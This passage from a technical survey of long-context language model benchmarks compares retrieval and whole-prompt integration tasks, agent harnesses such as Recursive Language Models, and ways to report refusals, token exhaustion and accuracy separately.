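When the researchers put the spaces first and the evidence right before the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, so distance doesn't fully explain the drop.

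These are small models from 2024, and larger ones did better. With blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on GSM8K and 2.1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained six to nine points on GSM8K. Designers therefore have to measure the effect of length for each model instead of subtracting a standard amount.

The recitation test is limited because a model that can recite the evidence when asked may not use all of it when solving the problem. In one example, the model listed that x₂ equals 100, then wrote that it couldn't calculate x₃ = x₂ + 46 because it didn't have the value of x₂. It could have failed to reason correctly or to look back at the right line.

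The researchers also tried a remedy that serves as a control. They asked the model to recite the relevant evidence, then gave it a new, short prompt containing only the recited text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. If a model fails on the long prompt but solves the problem from evidence it retrieved itself, finding the evidence wasn't the obstacle. Accuracy also rose without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so some of the gain came from the procedure rather than the shorter prompt.

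The choice of filler affects what the padded condition measures. Essays are realistic but can distract the model. Blank spaces avoid that problem, but long runs of them are unusual input. Masking requires access to the model's internals, so it isn't possible with most commercial models. For the customer messages, ordinary text on another subject is probably the best choice, as long as the designer reports which text was used.

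### Why a fact stated twice looks unnecessary

The evidence-only condition depends on knowing which parts of the prompt are the evidence. Researchers can check this by deleting or hiding parts of the prompt. *Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) calls a block of text *necessary* if hiding it changes the model's answer, and a set of blocks *sufficient* if the model still answers correctly when it can use only those blocks and the question.

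Allchin tested small models on prompts of 32 blocks, each containing one made-up record. When only one record held the answer, hiding that record changed the models' answers in 98% of the examples, while hiding another block chosen at random never did.

They disagree when a fact appears twice. Suppose customer 37 writes "I'd like to order a blue kettle", and a later message confirms the blue kettle:

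| Messages about the kettle that the model can read | Can it answer? |
|---|---|
| Order and confirmation | Yes |
| Order only | Yes |
| Confirmation only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

If two messages each contain enough information to answer the question, hiding either one leaves the answer unchanged. A test that hides one block at a time therefore finds no evidence, even though the model needs at least one of the messages. The designer should either hide all copies together or list every set of blocks that is sufficient.

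Allchin's procedure first looks for single blocks that are sufficient and counts all of them as evidence. If it finds none, it counts every block that changes the answer when hidden. On the tasks where one record is enough, the result matched the known evidence exactly in 70% to 82% of examples and included a correct sufficient set in more than 99%.

Sufficiency tests can also mislead. In some of Allchin's tasks, one record points to a second, which points to a third that contains the value. When only the third record was visible, the models often copied its value because there was no other to choose, so that record looked sufficient even though the models had not followed the chain. Designers can prevent this by leaving in some distractors with other plausible answers.

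Allchin's results suggest that checking which blocks the model attends to is not a good substitute for these tests. In a task where the same record was updated several times, attention covered at least one outdated record in every example. It took 13 to 15 blocks to account for 90% of the attention, but only about 1.5 blocks on average were evidence.

With a commercial model, a designer can replace a block with neutral text of the same length instead of masking it. In all 200 examples that Allchin checked, overwriting a record with filler gave the same result as masking it. The models tested had only about 10.7 million parameters and the texts were artificial, so this check is worth repeating on real documents.

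### Failures that look like poor integration

A low score on OOLONG suggests that a model failed to combine information, but the model may instead have misjudged the individual texts. To test this, Bertsch and Pratapa added the correct label to every text in the prompt and reran four models. Scores rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points.

The gain didn't consistently increase with length, as it should have if labelling errors were building up, and it was no larger for the weaker GPT-5-nano than for GPT-5. Labelling was therefore not the main obstacle. Similarly, when the questions about game transcripts came with explanations of the relevant rules, GPT-5 gained 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.6.

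The error could still come from finding the relevant lines or from counting them. A designer can separate the two by giving the model only the labels, without the texts, which shortens the prompt from 114,000 tokens to a few thousand. If the model then counts correctly, the long text was the problem, but if it still miscounts, it would have failed even if it had read the texts perfectly.

But some models did not always return an answer. At a context length of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output allowance while reasoning on 64% of the OOLONG-synth questions. It returned nothing for those questions and scored zero on them, so its overall score could not have exceeded 36%, however well it integrated the information in the others.

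Running out of tokens can also distort a comparison between prompt lengths. Gemini 3 Pro ran out on 45% of the questions with 256,000-token prompts but on only 11.8% with 512,000-token prompts, and its score went up slightly. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model handled longer prompts better.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 0% at every length because it almost always used its whole allowance of up to 256,000 tokens on reasoning. The version of the model that doesn't reason before answering scored 55.8% at a length of 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 scored below the random baseline. In a sample of its responses, 56.3% contained no answer, and about a quarter included reasoning about whether the task was possible.

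A score below chance is a useful warning sign. In the experiment with blank spaces, a Claude model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. Many of the responses were probably refusals or answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

### Reporting attempts and accuracy

Models can also decline to answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 often described OOLONG-synth's questions as impossible or impractical:

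| OOLONG-synth at 256,000 tokens | Attempted | Correct when attempted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 52.8% | 16.9% |

The last column is the product of the other two. GPT-5 got more than twice as many questions right overall as GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 got a larger share of its attempted questions right. Neither figure alone is a fair summary. The overall figure counts a refusal as a wrong answer, although someone who relies on the answer may prefer a refusal to an error. Accuracy on attempted questions favours a model that answers only the easy ones.

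A designer should therefore record one of five outcomes for each item: right, wrong, refused, out of tokens or unreadable. For each length, the report can then give the share of items attempted, the accuracy on those items and the overall accuracy. If the benchmark gives partial credit, the average score on attempted items replaces accuracy. The output limit and the reasoning setting belong in the same table, because both affect how many items a model finishes.

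To compare two models fairly, the designer can also calculate each model's accuracy on the items both attempted. If GPT-5.2 refused mostly hard questions, its lead over GPT-5 should shrink or disappear on these items.

Finally, the designer can rerun the unanswered items. For those that ran out of tokens, the designer can raise the limit or lower the reasoning setting. For those the model refused, the designer can tell it to answer even if unsure. GPT-5.2 would match GPT-5's overall accuracy if it got about 29% of its unanswered questions right. If it did no better on them than guessing, the refusals were justified.

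## Testing systems that search, split or compute over the prompt

The tests described so far send the whole prompt to a model in one call. Developers often put a long text in a file instead and give the model tools to search it, run code on it or send parts of it to other models. The software that provides these tools is called a *harness*, and a system is a model plus its harness.

For the complaint question, a short program could send each of the 1,000 messages to the model separately, with about 114 tokens of customer text per call, ask what the complaint is about and count the replies. The model would judge every message, but the program would combine the judgments. A right answer would show that the system can handle such questions, but it wouldn't show whether the model can answer them from a single 114,000-token prompt.

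The choice of harness can change a score a lot. Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, list four results for GPT-5 on 199 OOLONG-synth questions, the first three of them measured by Cao and colleagues (2026):

| How GPT-5 worked on the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Read it in one call | 59.2% |
| Recursive Language Model (described below) | 64.4% |
| Codex, a coding agent | 71.8% |
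| Agent that writes a script to start many other agents | 81.4% |

Part of the 22-point range is due to the size of the context window. The prompts have up to 4 million tokens but GPT-5's window holds 272,000, so the prompts in four of the 13 length groups don't fit in one call.

Splitting the text didn't remove the effect of length either. The system in the last row scored at least 93% on prompts of up to 16,000 tokens, but between 53% and 80% on prompts of 131,000 tokens or more. Apart from a handful of date questions, it did worst on numerical answers, so small labelling errors probably added up. A designer who saw only this decline might blame poor long-context reading, although each agent received only part of the text.

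### How a Recursive Language Model works

Zhang and colleagues designed the Recursive Language Model (RLM) for prompts that are too long or too dense for one call. For the complaint question, it would work like this:

1. The harness starts a Python session and stores the whole prompt in a variable. It also provides a function that sends any piece of text to a model.
2. The main model receives only a short description of the prompt, including its length, its first few lines and how to access the rest.
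3. The main model writes code. It might print ten messages to see their format, then write a loop that sends batches of 50 messages to another model and stores the labels.
4. The session runs the code and returns a shortened version of whatever the code printed.
5. The main model writes more code until the final answer is in a designated variable, which the harness returns.

The main model's own context therefore grows slowly. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, a 272,000-token window has room for about 136 rounds, and each round can start any number of calls.

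The *recursion depth* sets what those calls can do. At depth 0, the main model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models. At greater depths, the models it calls can have their own Python sessions.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls. They tested 50 OOLONG questions with 131,000-token prompts and the 20 OOLONG-Pairs queries with 32,000-token prompts:

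| | OOLONG score (%) | Average cost | OOLONG-Pairs score (%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one call | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 56.5 | $1.10 | 65.5 | $0.33 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

On OOLONG, running code without calling other models scored lower than reading the prompt directly. Zhang and colleagues saw systems without such calls fall back on keywords, which are a poor guide to a question's answer type. The improvement at depth 1 therefore seems to come from labelling the text in short pieces. GPT-5-mini did that labelling, so difficult labels probably don't explain GPT-5's lower score in a single call. The 12-point gain is uncertain, though, because the 50 questions probably share only two prompts.

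On OOLONG-Pairs, depth 0 already achieved about three quarters of the gain seen at depth 1. Much of GPT-5's difficulty in the single call was probably in writing out the long answer, since code can generate the pairs from a short list of users.

Some of the planning also came from the people who built the harness. Its instructions include examples of how to split a task, and Zhang and colleagues found that such examples greatly improved OOLONG scores, even when they were unrelated to the task. Splitting didn't always help. The RLM consistently beat GPT-5 only on prompts longer than about 16,000 tokens.

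### Why a reproduction got worse scores

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran the same harness with two other models in March 2026:

| Score (%) | One call | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, single needle | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, single needle | 100 | 85 | 70 |

Wang concludes that the harness makes models overthink, especially at depth 2. The logs partly support this. In one run, DeepSeek spent 741 seconds writing out and rechecking a simple tally. In another, it was asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, but it ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

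But Kimi K2's fall from 86.6% to 60.0% has other possible causes. Wang used the first 20 OOLONG prompts that had 1,000 to 65,000 tokens. One logged tally has four questions in one category and three in another, so at least some prompts were probably very short. Kimi K2 could already answer most of the questions in one call, so the harness could improve little and had many chances to introduce errors.

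Some of those errors were in the format of the answer. Instead of the answer itself, Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of Python that would print it. The harness also couldn't parse Kimi K2's output at first because it contained reasoning tags, which Wang had to strip out.

Answer format also explains DeepSeek's result. Wang found that the model had worked out the answers in one call but scored 0% because it gave them in long explanations that the scoring program didn't accept. The score therefore doesn't show a failure to integrate, and the rise to 42.1% is no evidence that splitting the prompt helped DeepSeek reason.

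Each condition had only 20 questions and one run, so Kimi K2's drop amounts to about five questions. Still, Zhang and colleagues also saw a model score lower at greater depth. Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0% on OOLONG at depth 1 and 26.0% at depth 2, which they attribute to syntax errors in its code. A system's score depends on how well the model can operate the harness, so a model that reads long prompts well can still score poorly.

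### Searching and splitting game transcripts

OOLONG-real is harder to divide, because a dice roll and its later correction may fall in different pieces of the transcript. Bertsch and Pratapa tested whether search could replace reading. They let GPT-5 run code and use a BM25 search tool that returned individual utterances, for up to five steps. With these tools, GPT-5 scored about 43% on prompts of one transcript, 16.2 points below the 59% it scored when reading directly. With two transcripts, the gap was 17.7 points.

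This is good evidence that a simple search agent can't replace reading the transcript, but weaker evidence that every question needs the full text, since 43% is far from zero and some questions ask about a single event. Five steps may also be too few, and BM25 is poorly suited to finding passages where players refer to a spell without naming it.

At least one model did better by splitting the prompt than by searching it. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on OOLONG-real transcripts of about 175,000 tokens. The model scored 20.7% when it read them directly, 20.6% when it could only run code and 33.3% as an RLM. Reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks in the RLM harness raised its RLM score to 49.5%. The weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 18.7% when it read the transcripts directly and 15.1% as an RLM.

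A system may also have to split the text because it exceeds the context window. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trained an agent with a 32,000-token window on transcripts of at least 55,000 tokens. A single agent with that window can only search for strings or read selected parts, whereas a recursive agent can pass every part to a sub-agent.

### The claim that long contexts are unnecessary

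In November 2026, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues argued in *You don't need long context* that models rarely need to hold a long text in their context. They stored each input in files and let Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search the files and read short passages. When the conversation reached a limit, such as 12,000 tokens, the model wrote a recap and continued in a new conversation containing only the task and the recap. This step is called *compaction*.

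Across seven long-input benchmarks and several context limits, the change from reading the full input ranged from −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus 4.5 and from +1.0 to +30.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the scores with the tightest limit for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full input → selective (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, full input → selective (%) | Does it need most of the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
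| LongBench v2 | 68.0 → 67.6 | 70.8 → 72.6 | Possibly for some questions |
| Loong | 70.1 → 79.3 | 79.3 → 82.7 | Mostly no: several documents, but limited passages from each |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 → 84.0 | 82.0 → 83.0 | No: facts from several reports |
| Needle in a haystack | 60.0 → 100 | 80.0 → 100 | No |
| RULER | 62.5 → 95.7 | 65.5 → 96.4 | Only two word-counting tasks out of 13 |
| Counting-Stars (all answers exact) | 65.1 → 81.2 | 76.6 → 81.2 | No: 32 marked numbers at any length |
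| BABILong | 67.1 → 92.0 | 70.7 → 94.0 | No: short facts hidden in books |

RULER's two word-counting tasks are the only clear integration tasks in the seven benchmarks, and the agents could solve those with code. None of the benchmarks requires a model to judge hundreds of texts by their meaning and combine the results, and Belcak and colleagues didn't test OOLONG. They also found that conversations stayed about the same length even when the documents were longer, and inferred that the tasks need little information, as one would expect of retrieval tasks.

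Some of the gains have simpler explanations. Opus 4.5's window holds 200,000 tokens, but the RULER prompts had 256,000 or 500,000, so it couldn't have read any of them whole. On Loong, going by the token totals, it wrote roughly 200 tokens per question with the full input and 4,200 with selective reading, which gave it far more room to reason. On LongBench v2, it wrote about 4,000 tokens per question either way, and its two scores were almost the same.

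Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out tasks that benefit from a long context. In their example, an agent has to recall individual results from a long series of coin tosses. Compaction must eventually fail because a recap of fixed size can't preserve them all. They propose saving every result in a file that the agent can search.

An agent that only has to count heads doesn't need the file, because a running total fits in any recap. An agent could likewise answer the complaint question by reading 50 messages at a time and carrying the totals forward, but it would have to read all 1,000 messages, and the instructions in this experiment told agents to read only what they needed. Finding contradictory messages is harder, because any earlier message might contradict a later one and a short recap can't hold them all.

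### Partial results that can be merged

Some counts look as if they can't be split. Suppose the question is how many different customers complained, and customers can write more than once. If 60 different customers complained in the first half of the messages and 50 in the second, the total could be anything from 60 to 110, because adding the two counts would count anyone who complained in both halves twice.

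A program can still process the halves separately if it keeps more than a count. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses HyperLogLog, an established method for estimating the number of different items. It converts each customer number into a position in a table and a rank, and high ranks are rare. Each position keeps its highest rank, so a customer who writes again doesn't change the table. A formula estimates the number of customers from the ranks. To merge two tables, the program keeps the higher rank at each position.

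For a table with *m* positions, the typical relative error is

$$\frac{1.04}{\sqrt{m}}$$

or 2.3% for the 2,048 positions that Song and colleagues used. The table takes up two kilobytes however many messages there are. In their tests, tables from as many as 256 segments merged into exactly the table that a single pass produced.

Two models then used the estimates as evidence to choose between two answers to questions such as whether more than 100 users had reported an error. On 174 questions based on OOLONG-synth texts, Qwen 3.6 scored 92.0% with the estimates and 28.7% when it answered directly from the full text. Gemma 4 scored 99.4% and 43.1% in the same two conditions.

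The comparison is weak evidence about reading, because the program built its tables from the dataset's own labels and user numbers. Once a model had the estimate, it only had to compare it with the threshold. Direct reading also automatically failed 80 of the 174 questions because they exceeded the 150,000-token limit. On the other 94, the best direct-reading method scored 57.4% with Qwen and 79.8% with Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing.

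Code that calculated exact answers scored 100% on a larger set of 1,200 questions, but the models had to write hundreds of tokens of code for each answer. Song and colleagues recommend exact methods when precision matters. Their work shows that asking for distinct customers doesn't prevent a system from splitting the task.

### Is a task that can be split a poor test?

One objection to OOLONG-synth is that nobody needs a model to integrate a long prompt if a loop of short calls gives the right answer. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* supports this objection. Successful runs typically stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, which suggests that agents succeeded by splitting the work into short steps.

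Pham and colleagues, who want to test harnesses, raise a different objection. A system can process the text in OOLONG with a fixed loop, without changing what it looks for based on what it has found, so the benchmark tests little of the planning that a good harness has to do.

Bertsch and Pratapa reply that the same loop would solve many other tests. In a needle test, a program could ask the model about each sentence in turn until it found the needle. They also argue that people upload large files, ask vague questions about them, and rarely divide the task for the model. They say OOLONG-real is harder to split.

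The first reply is right, but it only shows that needle tests have the same weakness. The second reply is a good reason to test models on undivided prompts, although the product that receives the file may split it without the user knowing. OOLONG-real resists simple search, but the gain for Qwen3.8-27B shows that splitting can still help.

The objection applies more strongly to comparing harnesses with OOLONG-synth than to testing models with it. A model that receives all the messages in one call without tools has to combine the judgments itself, even if a program could have done so. It may still split the task by labeling the messages one by one in its written reasoning, but it has to find and keep track of every item within one context.

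### Stating what the test covers

A benchmark should state whether it tests a model or a system, because the two need different rules:

| | Model | System |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | All of it, in one call | In files, pieces or any other form |
| Tools and further calls | None | Allowed and listed |
| Texts longer than the context window | Left out | Included |
| What to report | Input tokens received, reasoning setting and output limit | Every model used, the harness and its instructions, step limits, the longest call, total tokens and cost |
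| What a high score supports | The model can answer from a prompt of this length | The system can answer questions about a text of this length |

The length of the longest call is easy to record and shows the most text that any one call had to handle. If a system answers the complaint question but its longest call has 6,000 tokens, the result is not evidence of reasoning over 114,000 tokens.

A designer can measure what the harness adds by running the same model with the harness and in a single call, on texts that fit in the model's window. A fixed program that labels each message in a separate call and counts the labels is a useful third condition. If the program gets 95% and the single call gets 45%, the model can judge the messages but has trouble finding or combining them in a long prompt. If a system that plans its own approach gets only 60%, the problem is probably in its planning or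 its code.

### Using search to check an integration task

A system that can only search is a good way to check whether a task needs the whole prompt. The designer can let the model retrieve at most, for example, 10% of the messages and compare its score with the score it gets from the full prompt. The limit has to apply to the total over all searches, because an agent with unlimited steps could eventually retrieve everything.

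The check should exclude code, because a program can search the whole text for messages that contain the word "late" and give the model only the count. A keyword count is worth running separately, since a high score would mean the task doesn't require understanding the messages.

Search results are also a biased sample. A search for late deliveries might return 100 messages about late deliveries and none about broken parts, which makes it impossible to compare the two. The earlier check for sampling shortcuts avoids this bias because it hides a random 90% of the messages, so the designer should run both checks.

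A low score can simply mean that the search tool is bad. To rule this out, the designer can ask the same system some lookup questions about the same text, such as what customer 37 ordered:

| Complaint question, search only | Lookup questions, search only | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| About as good as with the full prompt | Good | A small part of the prompt is enough, so this isn't an integration task |
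| Much worse than with the full prompt | Good | The task probably needs more than 10% of the prompt |
| Much worse than with the full prompt | Poor | The search may have failed, so the check is inconclusive |

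## Reporting the two abilities separately

Once a benchmark has sound tasks of both kinds, its designer must decide how to report the scores. Zou and colleagues kept SSL and ASL tasks separate in ManyICLBench, which revealed results that a single average would have hidden.

### How an average can hide a decline

Mistral-Large, a 2024 model with 123 billion parameters, got much better at SSL tasks as its prompt grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, but it got worse at ASL tasks:

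| Mistral-Large, score (%) | 1k | 16k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 SSL tasks | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| 11 ASL tasks | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Average, half the weight to each group | 55.3 | 69.0 | 63.9 | 39.3 |
| Average over all 16 tasks | 57.6 | 65.9 | 58.7 | 30.8 |

Between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens, the SSL score rose by 28.6 points and the ASL score fell by 11.5. The average rises by 8.6 points if each group gets half the weight, so the longer prompt seems to have helped, but it rises by only 1.1 points if each task gets the same weight, so length seems to have made hardly any difference. Neither average shows that the model got worse at ASL, the larger group of tasks. Readers should be able to see that decline, though it may not be a failure to combine examples, since long prompts can damage a model's answers in other ways.

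The average rises only if SSL tasks have more than 29% of the weight. They have 31% in ManyICLBench because five of its 16 tasks are SSL tasks. If there were one fewer SSL task and the other four showed a typical gain, the average would have fallen by 0.8 points. The number of tasks in each group also has little to do with how people use a model. The ASL group is larger partly because four subjects from the same math dataset count as separate tasks.

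Averaging does less harm when the purpose is to rank models. A rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) measures how similar two rankings of the same *n* models are. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then, without ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For nine of ManyICLBench's models, the correlation between the SSL and ASL rankings at 64,000 tokens is 0.97. Only two of the 36 pairs of models change order, and one of those pairs differs by just 0.3 points on ASL tasks. In the other pair, Mistral Nemo beats Phi-3-Medium by 3.0 points on SSL tasks and loses by 5.9 on ASL tasks, so Nemo has the higher average only if SSL tasks get more than about two thirds of the weight.

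At 128,000 tokens, the correlation drops to 0.68 and nine pairs of models switch order. Mistral-Large beats the far smaller Phi-3-Mini by 13.2 points on SSL tasks but loses to it by 9.1 points on ASL tasks.

### Full and partial context in LongBench Pro

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, label every task by how much of the document it needs. Their benchmark has 1,500 questions about real English and Chinese documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Its 11 categories contain 25 tasks, and each category has at least one task of each kind:

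| Category | Full context | Partial context |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Put events from the whole text in order | Sort the content of one paragraph |
| Summarizing | Summarize the whole text | Summarize one subtopic |
| Checking | Find contradictions anywhere in the text | Find content that breaks a specific rule |
| Learning rules | Work out a rule from the whole context | Work out a rule from specified examples |

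Each question's label comes from the task definition. Language models drafted questions to fit a definition and explained their design, and human annotators checked that each question matched its label. In an audit of 300 questions, 99.3% had the correct language, length, task and label.

The audit is good evidence that the questions fit the definitions, but "full" only means that the evidence is in several distant parts of the document. A question that needs three paragraphs from three reports can count as full even though the rest of the text is irrelevant. Measuring scope as well would show which full tasks are integration tasks.

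Every model in the comparison scored 7.3 to 10.8 points lower on full tasks than on partial ones. The comparison is reasonably fair, because both kinds of task use the same scoring rule in 10 of the 11 categories.

Chen and colleagues also report averages above 80 for the retrieval category and 57.7 for aggregation and clustering. They conclude that models can locate information precisely but struggle to combine it. This larger gap is weaker evidence because the retrieval tasks give partial credit for a roughly correct ranking, whereas one of the aggregation tasks requires the exact share of every category. Both task categories also mix full and partial tasks.

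Even the 7-to-11-point gap doesn't prove that integration is a separate ability. It is about the same size for every model, as one would expect if the full tasks were simply harder. The evidence would be stronger if some models had a large gap and others had almost none. The gap also combines results from all six lengths, so it may already exist in short documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score was 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000, so length can't explain much of its difficulty with full tasks.

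Separate curves by length would settle this, but they need more questions. LongBench Pro has 140 full and 110 partial questions at each length. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, the gap between the two averages at a single length has a standard error of about five points.

### The profile of one small model

Verma did report separate curves for Qwen3-8B, whose tracking collapsed at lengths where its retrieval and word counting held up. With 30 trials per result, the 95% confidence intervals are wide:

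| Qwen3-8B at 28,000 tokens | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving four strings | 30 of 30 | 89–100% |
| Finding the most common words | 27 of 30 | 74–97% |
| Tracking six linked updates | 10 of 30 | 19–51% |

The first two intervals overlap, and a difference of three trials could easily be chance. Counting is the only one of the three tasks that uses most of the prompt, so the profile establishes a gap between tracking and the other two tasks, but not between retrieval and integration. Tasks that fit neither category need their own row, because a report with only "retrieval" and "integration" rows would have no good place for the tracking gap, which is the most important result.

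The gap also depends on the model. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B made no tracking errors at 2,000, 16,000 or 28,000 tokens.

Verma left out the 8,000-token tracking result because two summaries of the raw data disagreed. With a pass mark of 85%, Qwen3-8B passes at 2,000 tokens and fails at 16,000, so Verma reports its limit as somewhere between the two. For the larger models, Verma reports a limit of "at least 28,000" tokens. Reporting a range or a lower bound is more honest than giving an exact figure that nobody measured.

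Verma also discarded an early retrieval test in which Qwen3-8B found all the needles 25% of the time with four needles and 85% of the time with eight. More needles should not make the task easier, but the program that placed them had put more of them near the end of the prompt when there were eight. Averaging the tasks together could have hidden this mistake, which is easy to spot when each task is plotted separately.

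### Are the abilities statistically distinct?

If retrieval scores predicted integration scores almost perfectly, a benchmark could measure only one of them. The case for treating retrieval and integration as separate abilities would be weaker if retrieval scores predicted integration scores as well as they predict scores on other retrieval tasks, after accounting for each model's baseline ability. It would also be weaker if training a model only on retrieval improved its integration as much as training it on integration did.

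Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, tested 59 models on seven categories of long-context task. They calculated rank correlations between categories for 35 of the models at 128,000 tokens and found that model rankings often differed from one category to another. The original needle test did not correlate above 0.8 with any realistic category. They argue that summarizing a text and learning from many examples are different abilities from recalling facts.

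Their published scores for 22 models allow a closer check. These are the rank correlations between four of the categories at 128,000 tokens:

| | Recall of planted facts | Questions about retrieved passages | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about retrieved passages | 0.64 | | |
| Summarization | 0.60 | 0.75 | |
| Many-shot classification | 0.23 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Recall and questions about passages are retrieval tasks. Many-shot classification should mostly count as retrieval too, because models do well when given only the similar demonstrations. Summarization is the closest to an integration task. If there were only two abilities, the three retrieval categories should correlate best with each other. Instead, questions about passages correlate best with summarization, and classification does not correlate well with any other category.

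The same model can perform very differently on two kinds of retrieval. When prompts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, Mistral Nemo's recall fell from 99.9% to 14.6%, while its many-shot classification improved from 68.6% to 84.0%. Gemini 1.5 Flash's recall barely changed, from 93.5% to 91.2%, but its classification fell from 74.2% to 28.1%. A benchmark should therefore report needle tests and similar-example tests in separate rows, even though both are retrieval tasks.

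Some of these differences come from the answer format. When Yen and colleagues replaced the label names with numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often failed to give a label at all. They also suspect that heavy training to follow instructions made some commercial models worse at learning from examples.

*MMLongBench* (2025), which tests models that read images as well as text, reports a similar pattern. Many-shot classification correlates weakly with the other categories, while needle tests and questions about retrieved passages correlate closely with each other. Summarization and questions about long documents have a correlation of 0.88, probably because both use PDF pages as images, so a high correlation between two tasks can come from a shared format rather than a shared ability.

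Very low scores can make a task look unrelated to the others. In *LongBench* (2023), a passage-counting task correlates with almost no other task, but only because the models were close to guessing, so their ranking on it was mostly noise.

The same problem complicates a newer result from Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*. They compared 11 open-weight models on their own short tests of separate skills and on three realistic benchmarks. Scores on the retrieval test had a correlation of 0.95 with the average of the realistic benchmarks. The correlation was 0.91 for a test of combining facts from several sources and only 0.17 for OOLONG-synth.

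The multi-source test needs only a few scattered facts, so it isn't a whole-prompt test. The first two figures and the 0.94 correlation between scores on the two tests are therefore weak evidence for a single ability. Both tests also require the model to solve small questions planted in the text, which would push the correlation up.

OOLONG-synth's low correlation with the three realistic benchmarks could mean that counting over a whole prompt is a different ability. Two of those benchmarks, LooGLE and Loong, would hardly test that ability, since by ETHIC's measure they require only about a tenth and a seventh of their text. Alternatively, several of the 11 models may have run out of tokens before they answered, as other open-weight models did on OOLONG. Xiao and colleagues treat the low correlation as a weakness of OOLONG-synth, but it is a weakness only if the realistic benchmarks cover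 everything people need from long prompts.

### What factor analysis and training experiments add

Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying factors that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation. AA-LCR, the only one of the ten benchmarks devoted to long prompts, had a loading of 0.875 on this factor, so the factor accounts for about 77% of the variation in AA-LCR scores.

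This is strong evidence that models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. It can't show whether retrieval and integration are separate abilities, because the analysis includes only one long-context score.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors across 60 models and 44 tasks. One factor, which they named long-document comprehension, covers both SQuAD, where the model extracts an answer from a passage, and XSum, where it summarizes a news article. Extracting and summarizing information therefore did not separate into different factors, but these texts are far shorter than the prompts in a long-context benchmark.

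The number of factors depends heavily on which models and tests the analysis includes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that produced three factors and another study that produced two.

Training experiments are more direct, because they change one ability and measure what happens to the others. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, turned records of AI agents at work into three kinds of training data. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B on each kind, then gave all the copies the same final training:

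| Score (%) | MRCR | GraphWalks | GSM-Infinite | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training only | 16.6 | 24.1 | 7.4 | 55.9 |
| Also trained on retrieval | 21.6 | 29.8 | 6.9 | 62.9 |
| Also trained on combining documents | 19.9 | 33.5 | 7.2 | 63.4 |
| Also trained on tracking changes to files | 19.4 | 32.8 | 12.2 | 64.2 |

Each kind of data helped most on a different benchmark. Retrieval data was best for MRCR, which requires finding one of several similar passages, but did not help with the arithmetic problems in GSM-Infinite. This supports distinguishing retrieval from whole-prompt reasoning. However, retrieval data also raised the CorpusQA score by 7.0 points, close to the 7.5-point gain from data on combining documents.

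Part of that shared gain may be unrelated to retrieval, because the three copies also trained on 30 billion tokens of general text that the model in the first row did not. The differences between the three copies are more informative, but some are under two points and each copy comes from a single training run.

ManyICLBench provides more evidence that the two abilities are not independent. Among the nine models, those that gained most on SSL tasks between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens also tended to hold up best on ASL tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Comparing changes instead of scores removes much of the effect of baseline ability, so some models seem to handle long prompts better in general. However, nine models from five families are a small sample.

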